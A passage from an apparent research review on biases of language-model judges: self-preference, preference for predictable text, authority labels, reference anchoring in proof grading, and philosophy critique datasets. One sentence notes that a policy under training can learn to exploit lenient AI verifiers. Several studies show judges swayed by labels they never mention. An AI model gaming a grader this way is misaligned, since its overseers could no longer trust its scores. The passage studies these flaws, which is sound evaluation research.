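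The experiment also did not include a condition without a reference. In that condition, the judge would have only its stored knowledge as a standard of correctness, and would rely on it especially if it first answered the question itself. In philosophy, that knowledge may be broader than a single reference answer, since the training texts contain objections and minority views as well as the standard position. The results on famous people and stable facts suggest that stored knowledge will influence the judge most on questions whose usual answer the texts repeat most often.

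### Preference for probable text

A judge may also favour familiar wording, whether or not it agrees with the content. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, came to this idea by studying why judges favour their own answers. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and had eight models judge the same pairs. Their measure of bias compares two rates of agreement with the users:

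bias = P(judge agrees | user preferred the judge's own answer) − P(judge agrees | user preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the users who preferred its answer and 42.5% of those who preferred the other, a bias of 0.52. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in quality. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, so GPT-4 may have been right to disagree with some of the 278 votes against it.

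To look for a cause, the researchers measured the perplexity of each answer, which is low when the judge assigns the text a high probability. They could not do this for GPT-4, so they used six older open models and, in a later test, several from the Llama family. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the users' in each group. Four of the six older models favoured the more probable answer more strongly than users did, and so did the Llama models. For most of the older judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. The researchers concluded that judges prefer familiar text, and that their own text tends to be the most familiar.

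More recent work casts doubt on the second half of that conclusion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly on criteria that a program could check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. For nine open models, the researchers could also compare outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, judges still overrated their own failing code about 1.5 times as often as other models' failing code, though on medical answers the ratio was only 1.03. So familiarity does not fully explain why judges favour their own outputs.

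An answer's perplexity may affect judges' choices to some extent. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied comparisons between answers in different languages, reports a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. That accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preference, and part of the correlation may come from real differences in quality.

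### Typicality in human ratings

Judges could have learned a taste for familiar text from people. Developers train chat models, which also serve as judges, partly on human ratings of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that these ratings contain a "typicality bias", and they modelled the reward that the ratings imply as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

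Here r_true is the true usefulness of answer y for request x, and ε is noise. π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the answer under a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If α is positive, raters tend to prefer the more probable of two equally useful answers.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each plus or minus 0.07. Under the standard preference model they used, a reward gap of 0.57 gives the higher-scoring answer a 64% chance of being preferred.

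But two equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and this method would count that advantage as bias. The requests were also everyday ones, so the estimate doesn't carry over directly to philosophy. The researchers were mainly interested in how the bias reduces variety in trained models, not in how it affects judges.

If judges do absorb the bias from human ratings, their preference for predictable text should grow as developers train them on such data. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on short stories. They used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Every copy judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The stories the models wrote became more predictable with training, but when the models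 judged which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The data don't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

This is evidence against the idea that preference training makes judges more conventional, though only for two small model families judging fiction. It doesn't rule out a preference for conventional writing that existed before that training. OLMo-2's base model already favored the more predictable story by about 2 points on an average pair.

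When asked which story was "more creative", all the trained judges failed a basic check that required them to prefer a story to the same words in random order. One Zephyr model picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better". Designers who add "reward creativity" to the prompt to offset a novelty penalty should therefore test whether the judge can tell originality from nonsense.

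Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They failed because the methods that made stories less predictable also made some incoherent. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, they preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that prefers predictable text may therefore often be right. Measuring an unfair preference for predictability requires texts of equal quality, as does measuring the novelty penalty.

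We also learn little about new ideas from these studies, because perplexity depends on the wording of the whole text. If 20 tokens of a 500-token essay state a surprising claim, and each adds 4 nats of surprise (a nat is a unit of log-probability), the essay's average rises by only 0.16 nats per token. The two stories in an average pair in the experiment differed by 0.30 to 0.45. Gettier's sentences about coins and a Ford are plain English, so a preference for predictable wording would probably hurt him little, but a conflict with what the judge has learned about knowledge could hurt him much more.

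### Labels of authority

Recognised experts usually support standard positions, and judges respond to that kind of signal. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories to judge. They attached invented authorship labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and had the models judge again.

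On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as a human expert's and the other as from an unknown source. Swapping the labels reduced this to 44%, a shift of 18 points. Labelling the author "human" instead of "expert" produced a shift of 7 points, which could be noise with only 100 pairs. On the stories, swapping "human" and "LLM" labels shifted Gemini's choices by 22 points. The labels never appeared in either model's explanations of its choices, so reading those explanations would not have revealed the effect.

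Date labels affected GPT-4o even more. It chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. This preference for newer answers could help a new argument if the judge can identify it as new, but deference to experts would still count against an argument that no expert has endorsed.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, extended the test to six judges, none newer than 2025. All six favoured stories with the recent date, by 9 to 71 points. On the factual questions, two judges sometimes mentioned the dates in their explanations, Gemma 3 in 46% of them and Qwen3 in 57%. A separate study, *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), put the author label in the filenames of 90 texts, some of them academic. Judges had a small, persistent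 preference for human authors over language models. The label often had a larger effect that varied with the context, which makes it hard to correct with a fixed adjustment.

Author labels matter less in training, where all the answers to a question come from the same policy and usually carry no label. But a prompt may label the reference as factually correct, as RefEval's does, and this gives it an authority that the policy's answers lack. Those answers can also gain authority by citing sources. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that fake citations sway both language-model and human judges. An essay with a new argument may lack the real authorities that an essay defending a standard position can cite for its conclusion.

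## Evidence from mathematical proofs

To distinguish a novelty penalty from a fair low mark, researchers have to know which unusual arguments are sound. Philosophers often disagree about this, but mathematicians mostly agree. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or come close to selection, mark more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader independently makes a mistake with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

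0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of only about 5% per grader.

Many theorems also have several valid proofs. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad depends on the fact that if a polynomial with real coefficients has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero, its roots cannot all be real and distinct. One proof uses Rolle's theorem, which guarantees a root of the derivative between any two roots of the polynomial. If the roots were all real and distinct, the roots of each successive derivative would be too, but the two zero coefficients eventually produce a derivative with a double root at zero. Another proof uses Descartes' rule, which limits the number of real roots by counting sign changes among the coefficients. A judge whose reference contains only the first proof should still give the second full marks.

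Proofs are a milder test than Gettier's argument because both proofs about polynomials reach the conclusion in the reference answer, while Gettier's argument rejects the conclusion in its reference answer. Mathematics can show how judges treat a new argument for an accepted result, but not how they treat a new result.

### Grading with and without a reference

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built the ProofBench dataset from 145 problems set in six competitions between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, 435 in total. Three experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, a scale that leading competitions use.

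For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reference solutions into a marking scheme listing checkpoints that earn points, observations that earn nothing, and deductions for typical mistakes. The experts used the scheme as a guide to the expected solution and were told to credit valid alternatives. Two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

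Six models then judged the same proofs with no context, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, or with both. The table gives the average signed error, which is the judge's score minus the experts' score. A positive number means the judge was too generous.

| Judge | No context | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
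| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge graded too generously without context. A reference solution made the judges less generous, but did not make any of them too harsh on average. It also made the grades more accurate. For o3, the average absolute error, which ignores whether a grade was too high or too low, fell from 1.68 points to 1.33 with the reference solution, 1.07 with the marking scheme alone, and 0.96 with both.

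With only the marking scheme, o3 and GPT-5 graded more harshly than the experts. They may have been penalizing proofs that left the expected path, but they also had stricter instructions. They had to follow the scheme "exactly", while judges that also saw the reference could treat the scheme as advice and had to award a valid alternative method the points for the equivalent checkpoints. The difference between −0.38 and −0.01 therefore reflects both the added reference and the looser instruction.

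### Strict and flexible instructions

Ma and colleagues also compared instructions while giving the judge both texts each time. The flexible instruction was the one just described, which admits alternative methods. They describe the strict one as penalising any deviation from the scheme, although its prompt still presents the reference as not necessarily the only valid solution. (*QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a small model to write proofs, later tested this strict prompt among five grader prompts.)

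The table includes Kendall's tau, which compares how the judge and the experts order proofs of the same problem. Tau is 1 if they always agree on the order and −1 if they always disagree.

| Judge and instruction | Signed error | Absolute error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, flexible | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| o3, strict | −0.30 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, flexible | +0.63 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
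| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strict | +0.32 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini, flexible | +0.76 | 1.37 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini, strict | +0.40 | 1.27 | 0.44 |

The strict instruction lowered all three judges' average scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made o3 less accurate, because its average had been almost exactly right. The two weaker judges became more accurate, because they had been scoring too high and the reduction corrected part of the error. Ma and colleagues conclude that strong judges can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance.

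That advice may be wrong for training, even with the weaker judges. All three judges ranked the proofs less accurately under the strict instruction, and for GRPO a judge's ranking matters more than how high it scores overall. But the drops in tau are small, and each problem had only three proofs to rank.

The averages also don't show which proofs lost points. Taking 0.3 points off every proof would lower the average by the same amount as taking 3 points off every tenth proof. If those proofs were valid but used unusual methods, the novelty penalty would be severe. But a strict judge might equally have deducted the points for missing steps, whatever the method.

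### Good proofs gained from context

In ProofBench, o3 gave proofs that the experts had graded 5 to 7 an average of 0.8 points more when it had both a reference and a grading scheme than when it had neither. If these texts mainly made judges mark down sound work, those scores would have fallen. On proofs that the experts had graded 0 to 2, o3's grades were 1.7 points too high when it had neither text.

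Ma and colleagues think that a judge without context has difficulty assessing how much of a problem a proof has solved. Without context, o3 overrated proofs by 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well. But the context also helped on problems it could solve, where it raised the scores by 0.9 points. In one example, from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, o3 without context described a proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With context, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1.

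Context also helped o3 choose among proofs of the same problem. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded all 464. They then had ProofGrader, a judge that takes the median of five o3 gradings, choose among the proofs using both texts and the flexible instruction. Its choices averaged 4.14 points. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62, and those of an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Among single o3 judges that gave scores from 0 to 7, the one with both texts chose better than the one with only a reference, which chose better than the one with no context.

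This is good evidence that references help with ordinary proofs. It doesn't rule out a penalty on rare ones, because an average gain of 0.8 can include large losses on a few proofs.

References matter less when the judge only has to decide whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges 292 proofs with and without the official solution, mainly to check whether having seen solutions in training gave judges an advantage. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%. They found no statistically significant gains. Gemini's loss amounts to about eight proofs, and overall accuracy does not show whether those proofs were correct but differed from the official solution.

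### Where ProofGrader went wrong

ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. To find the causes of these errors, Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of its five gradings differed from the experts' score by two points or more.

ProofGrader gave some proofs too much credit because they mirrored the structure of the marking scheme. In one case, o3's tidy solution to an Asia Pacific olympiad problem contained a false central claim, so reference anchoring produced a false positive. ProofGrader could also be too generous to elaborate methods, which means an impressive new framework can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, it gave too much credit to a proof that Gemini had built around a "height function" without checking that its paths never cross, as the method required.

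ProofGrader gave some proofs undeserved low marks because it deducted points for a wrong approach that DeepSeek-R1 had abandoned before finding a valid proof. In other cases it counted one flaw twice or deducted points for not justifying trivial steps. Ma and colleagues do not list unusual methods among the causes. This suggests that the flexible instruction may work as intended, although a problem that affects few proofs could easily be missing from a sample of 50.

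### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

A complete proof by a new method can earn full marks on its own merits. An unfinished one is harder to grade because the judge has to estimate how much progress it makes, and marking schemes usually measure progress through the steps of the official solution.

When ProofBench's experts reviewed early marking schemes written by a model, they found that one divided the points among the steps of the official solution. The competition's own scheme for that problem instead gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student proved, by any method. The experts' explanation was that the model could not anticipate other approaches without explicit examples.

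Other projects have built the same limit into their prompts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions. Its prompt for writing marking schemes permits parallel routes only if the official solution contains them, and forbids the model to add its own solution. In the grading prompt of *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a complete and rigorous proof earns 7 points by any route, but the single point for partial progress requires progress "explicitly mentioned in the grading guidelines", so an incomplete proof by another route may get 0. *RefGrader* (2025) found that using a set of candidate reference solutions in a multi-step grading process improves partial credit.

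A philosophy essay rarely settles its question the way a complete proof does, so most of its marks are for progress, such as raising a good objection or drawing a useful distinction. A rubric that lists only the steps of the standard argument has no obvious way to credit these contributions.

Ma and colleagues also tested how much o3's accuracy depended on using the same marking scheme as the experts. They replaced each scheme with a new one generated by the same model and prompt, or with one written by o3.

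| Marking scheme | Absolute error | Scores within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The one the experts used | 0.96 | 76.5% |
| A new one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 | 70.0% |
| A new one by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% |

The loss of accuracy could simply be because two reasonable schemes can divide seven points differently. But it also suggests that the scheme influenced the experts' own grades, even though they were told not to treat it as a checklist. The experts could also consult a model's verdict. If these aids led them to underrate unusual work, a judge with the same bias would appear accurate.

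### Full and blind grading in 2026

More recent judges still grade olympiad proofs less reliably than experts do. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4. Fourteen of them graded the 48 proofs that experts had graded, both with the reference solution and marking scheme (full grading) and with only the problem and the proof (blind grading).

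The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. The best model result was 0.69 with full grading and 0.53 with blind grading. The table shows results from majority votes over 16 gradings.

| Judge | Kappa, full | Kappa, blind | Signed error, full | Signed error, blind |
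|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |

The context helped the stronger judges on average, but some other judges graded better without it. It also made 13 of the 14 judges more generous, whereas in ProofBench it had made all six less generous. GPT-5 was a judge in both studies. With context, its average error fell from +1.03 to +0.30 in ProofBench but rose from −0.56 to +0.98 in this study.

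The most likely reason is that Ospanov and colleagues made their proofs by inserting errors into the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so even a badly broken proof kept much of the reference's structure and vocabulary. ProofBench's proofs were the models' own attempts. If judges reward similarity to the reference, edited copies of it should score higher when compared with it, as they did. The two studies also used different prompts and problems, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

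Two judges accepted steps they had faulted in blind grading once they had the reference and marking scheme. Kimi K2.5 graded one worthless proof 16 times in each condition. Its blind grades averaged 0.69 points, and it listed six major faults, including a misconceived graph. With the reference and scheme, it gave the proof 7 points every time and called the same graph construction viable. On another proof, GPT-5 mini objected in blind grading that a key inequality had no clear derivation, but with the reference and scheme it called the inequality "clear and valid". Ospanov and colleagues think the smaller judges match each line of the scheme to similar words in the proof and miss that an early mistake invalidates the later steps.

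Repeating the grading did not correct the generosity. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 gradings agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs, so a majority vote mostly repeated the same errors. Ospanov and colleagues therefore built MABGrader. The model first writes a defence of each possible score from 0 to 7, and then rates how well the defences hold up. A selection rule directs most of the ratings to scores that have rated well so far or have been rated less often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its signed error from +1.38 to +0.34. Part of the gain may come from a rule that breaks ties in favour of the lower score, which helps when the usual error is generosity. On Qwen3.5 27B, the method changed the signed error from +1.81 to −0.98.

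All 48 proofs began as reference solutions, so none takes an unusual route. The study therefore provides evidence that a proof can earn undeserved points by resembling the reference, but it doesn't measure whether sound proofs lose points for differing from it.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

Many mathematics problems have a final answer that a program can compare with the reference, but these programs often reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews research on such errors, reports that rule-based programs accept only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, though at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Of the 226,000 rejected responses checked in one audit, 38.5% were correct.

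Rule-based programs reject more correct answers when the answers come in less uniform formats. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three such programs on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of more varied questions, and found that they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of correct answers. During training, each false negative counts against an answer that deserved a reward. AI judges can recognise more equivalent forms, but *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that they tend to accept wrong answers instead, because a policy can learn to exploit them.

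These errors have little to do with original reasoning. *TinyV* (2025) traced most of the false negatives it found to differences in language, formatting and notation. The program checks only the final answer, so an unusual method that reaches the expected answer does as well as a standard one. Checking only the conclusion of a philosophy essay would not be neutral in the same way, because the program would fail Gettier for rejecting the accepted definition of knowledge, however good his argument was.

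*Where the Verifier Fails* also offers a way to find false negatives without asking a person or another model. The method rewrites a correct answer by a rule that preserves its meaning, such as replacing 1/2 with 0.5, and checks whether the program still accepts it. Because the rewritten answer is also correct, any rejection is an error. A similar test with paraphrased essays could show whether a judge depends on the reference's wording, but not whether it penalizes novel arguments, because a paraphrase contains no new argument.

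### Valid proofs by other methods

The most direct observation of a penalty comes from a university course. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared grading by o3-mini and by teaching assistants on 30 student submissions to a five-part proof question. The judge was given a rubric and the instructor's solution. Two copies of the model graded each part, and a third chose between their results. Where the judge and the teaching assistants disagreed, the researchers found that the judge sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and gave a lower mark because the approach differed significantly.

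The study doesn't report how often this happened. The judge agreed with graduate assistants on the quality of solutions 67% of the time, while undergraduate assistants agreed with the graduate assistants 87% of the time. Only part of this gap comes from unusual methods, and how much is unknown, because the judge also treated small errors as major and objected to skipped steps that the course allowed. The study also didn't test the judge without the instructor's solution, and o3-mini is a small, older model.

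There appears to be no published study that separates valid proofs by unusual methods and measures what a reference costs them. Problems with two known solutions would make this fairly simple. For the polynomial problem, researchers could collect correct proofs by Rolle's theorem (R) and by Descartes' rule (D), then have a judge grade each proof twice, once with a reference of each kind. If s(R | D) is the average score of the Rolle proofs when the reference uses Descartes' rule, then:

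average loss from a mismatch = ½ × [s(R | R) − s(R | D) + s(D | D) − s(D | R)]

The same proofs appear in both conditions, so differences in their quality cancel out. A positive result would show that the judge takes points off sound proofs for differing from the reference. But both theorems are well covered in the judge's training data, so the experiment would measure only the effect of the reference. A proof that used a method absent from that data might lose further points.

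## Evidence from philosophical arguments and research ideas

Philosophers agree much less than mathematicians about which conclusions are true, but they often agree about which arguments are good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) relied on this difference in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* when they built the main dataset behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index. They point out that few high-level philosophical debates have ended in agreement, though both sides often accept that particular arguments matter.

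The dataset is the best source on how judges treat philosophical arguments, although it was not designed to measure a novelty penalty. In several other studies, judges tended to overrate the novelty of research ideas, which at first seems like evidence against the penalty.

### Rating critiques of a position

The dataset is now called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each item pairs a position, which is a text defending some view, with a critique that argues against it. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Experts give every critique seven ratings between 0 and 1:

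- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what share of the critique's statements are true.
- **Clarity:** whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether the critique keeps to one objection.
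- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

The overall rating starts from strength multiplied by centrality. A critique that half refutes a claim that half the position depends on would start at 0.25. Raters then adjust this number for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

Suppose the position is that knowledge is justified true belief, and the critique is Gettier's argument. The critique attacks the whole position and refutes it, so centrality, strength and the overall rating should all be close to 1. A critique that only said most epistemologists reject the definition would get 0 for strength, because appeals to authority earn no credit under the rubric. Raters also should not mark a critique down for being familiar, and should imagine meeting it for the first time.

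Familiarity should therefore have little effect on the experts' ratings, though it may have some, since insight can raise a middling critique from about 0.5 to 0.6 and raters may find a new point more insightful than an old one. Still, the ratings come close to measuring quality regardless of whether an argument is standard, as the definition of the novelty penalty requires. None of the seven ratings measures how familiar a critique is, so LMCA does not measure the penalty itself.

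In September 2025 the dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 positions, and language models had written about half of the critiques. When Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, they reported that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, by August 2026. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources. To find hard cases, the team generated many critiques with models and selected from those on which its best judges disagreed. It also added some that the best judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The dataset is therefore harder than a set of ordinary essays would be, and judges probably make more mistakes on it.

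Raters' own views still influence how they rate arguments. One position holds that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. A critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call only one of them unfree, since neither can walk. One expert gave this critique 0.35 overall and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They still disagreed after discussion because they differed about how compelling the comparison was.

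Such cases were uncommon. In a test set of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained after discussion. The raters came to agree closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views of its conclusion.

### Aunt Dahlia and the hidden "ought"

Many philosophers accept that no moral conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises, a principle known as the is–ought gap. One position in LMCA claims to bridge the gap with this argument:

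1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look descriptive. According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports a belief, so a person who denies that anyone has moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that a neighbour believes in God.

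Another critique is aimed at premise 2. If everything Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument has a moral premise after all. The same experts scored this critique 1, 1 and 0.95.

Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of premise 1 at 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It correctly described the premise as "grammatically descriptive", but wrote that the belief's content "smuggles in normative content", and called this "a well-known fallacy". The usual way to answer such arguments is to look for a hidden "ought" among the premises. That works here, but the hidden "ought" is in premise 2. Opus 4 seems to have credited the critique for giving a standard reply without checking that the reply applied to premise 1.

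This error is a false positive, the opposite of the novelty penalty, because a familiar reply gained undeserved points. Either error can distort a ranking. Cooper and colleagues score judges partly on how they rank pairs of critiques of the same position. A judge loses the difference between the two expert ratings if it puts a pair in the wrong order, and half the difference if it gives both critiques the same score. If Opus 4 had also given 0.9 to the critique of premise 2, it would have lost 0.5 for the tie, even though its score for the better critique was nearly right.

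The case was among Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, so the size of the error is not typical. Cooper and colleagues do consider the type of failure typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. Haste or a preference for standard replies could therefore explain the error equally well, and one case is not enough to tell which did.

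### How closely judges agree with experts

In the 2025 tests, judges with a simple prompt rated critiques in 856 pairs. The average loss was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5. Cooper and colleagues had worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, but newer and larger models generally judged better. Turning on reasoning mode made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training does not carry over to philosophy.

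On a measure that also uses the individual ratings, GPT-5 agreed less with the main rater than a second expert did. On the 209 critiques that both people had rated, GPT-5's loss was 0.208 and the second expert's was 0.139.

LMCA makes up 60% of the 2026 index, and a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory make up 20% each. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The score's ceiling of about 85 is a correlation of about 0.85.

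Claude Opus 5 had the best index score in August 2026, 73.6. Full marks on the other two tests would supply 40 of those points, so its LMCA score must be at least:

(73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56

The true figure is higher if Opus 5 lost points elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues say the highest LMCA scores are well below the ceiling, and they loosely expect models to start approaching it around August 2027.

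Even a judge near the ceiling could have a large novelty penalty. Suppose the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, one critique in twenty is unfamiliar, and familiarity has no connection with quality. An imaginary judge copies the experts' ratings exactly, except that it takes 0.3 off every unfamiliar critique. Its correlation with the experts is then:

0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 0.3² × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.98

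A judge can also agree with the experts for the wrong reasons. In the 2025 version of LMCA, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and model-written ones were more often weak, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising their style. A later project, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, fine-tuned a judge on such ratings and found that most of the improvement came from distinguishing among low-quality critiques, many of them model-written.

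### Familiar and unfamiliar arguments of equal quality

No published study appears to compare judges' scores for familiar and unfamiliar philosophical arguments that experts consider equally good. The nearest test is in *Argument Collapse* (2026), which used essays on public debates. In 102 of the debates, some essays shared a main argument and others had a unique one. Automated evaluators preferred the shared arguments. This preference was weaker, but still present, when they assessed argument quality or creative writing.

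A novelty penalty would produce this result, and argument quality is close to what a judge of philosophy essays should assess. But people may share an argument because it is good, so if the unique arguments were worse on average, some or all of the preference was fair. The researchers suggest only that evaluators may favour more widely held views.

The same study compared 550 pairs of human and model essays that made equivalent main arguments. Nearly all the evaluators preferred the model's essay. Presentation can therefore change an argument's score considerably, so a test of the novelty penalty should have the same writer or model write up both kinds of argument.

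Familiarity is also hard to measure. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), which concerns student essays, notes that no human rater can keep a whole collection in mind while judging how rare an argument is. Raters also tire, and the order in which they read essays affects their marks. The paper therefore proposes software that measures rarity across the collection and keeps originality separate from quality.

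Researchers could combine this idea with LMCA. They could have several models write many critiques of each position and count how often each of the dataset's critiques turned up among them. Taking only critiques that the experts had rated as strong, they could then estimate:

novelty penalty ≈ mean(judge − experts | common critique) − mean(judge − experts | rare critique)

If judges overrated common critiques by 0.05 and underrated rare ones by 0.15, the penalty would be 0.20. This calculation includes only strong critiques, so it would exclude the failed reply to Aunt Dahlia's argument. Applying the same formula to the weak critiques would show whether judges give stock replies undeserved credit more generally.

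### Questions drawn from an encyclopedia

Philosophy also has a benchmark whose reference answers come from a canonical source. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A model extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote them as explicit premises and conclusions, and expert reviewers kept about two-thirds of them. The model being tested receives either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and has to supply the missing part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the answer by matching its claims to those in the reference.

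Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, which here counts matching claims instead of matching words. Models lost some points because of how claims were matched. One reference answer was that deception and breaking promises are wrong. A model that listed these as two claims could score 0 because neither matched the whole reference, even though together they were equivalent to it. When the researchers told the models how many premises to supply, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on questions that asked for premises.

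The judge marked down some of these answers for dividing the content differently from the reference, even though none contained anything new. The size of the effect is uncertain because the judge agreed only moderately with a human grader (kappa of about 0.52).

The benchmark tests whether a model can reconstruct a particular argument, so it is fair to reject a different argument for the same conclusion, but this would be unfair if developers used the score to train models to argue well. One sample question asks for the premises behind the claim that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. The reference uses the experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees pleasure but cuts the user off from reality. An answer might argue instead that a torturer's pleasure in the victim's pain has no value. This argument could be sound, but its premises would match nothing in the reference.

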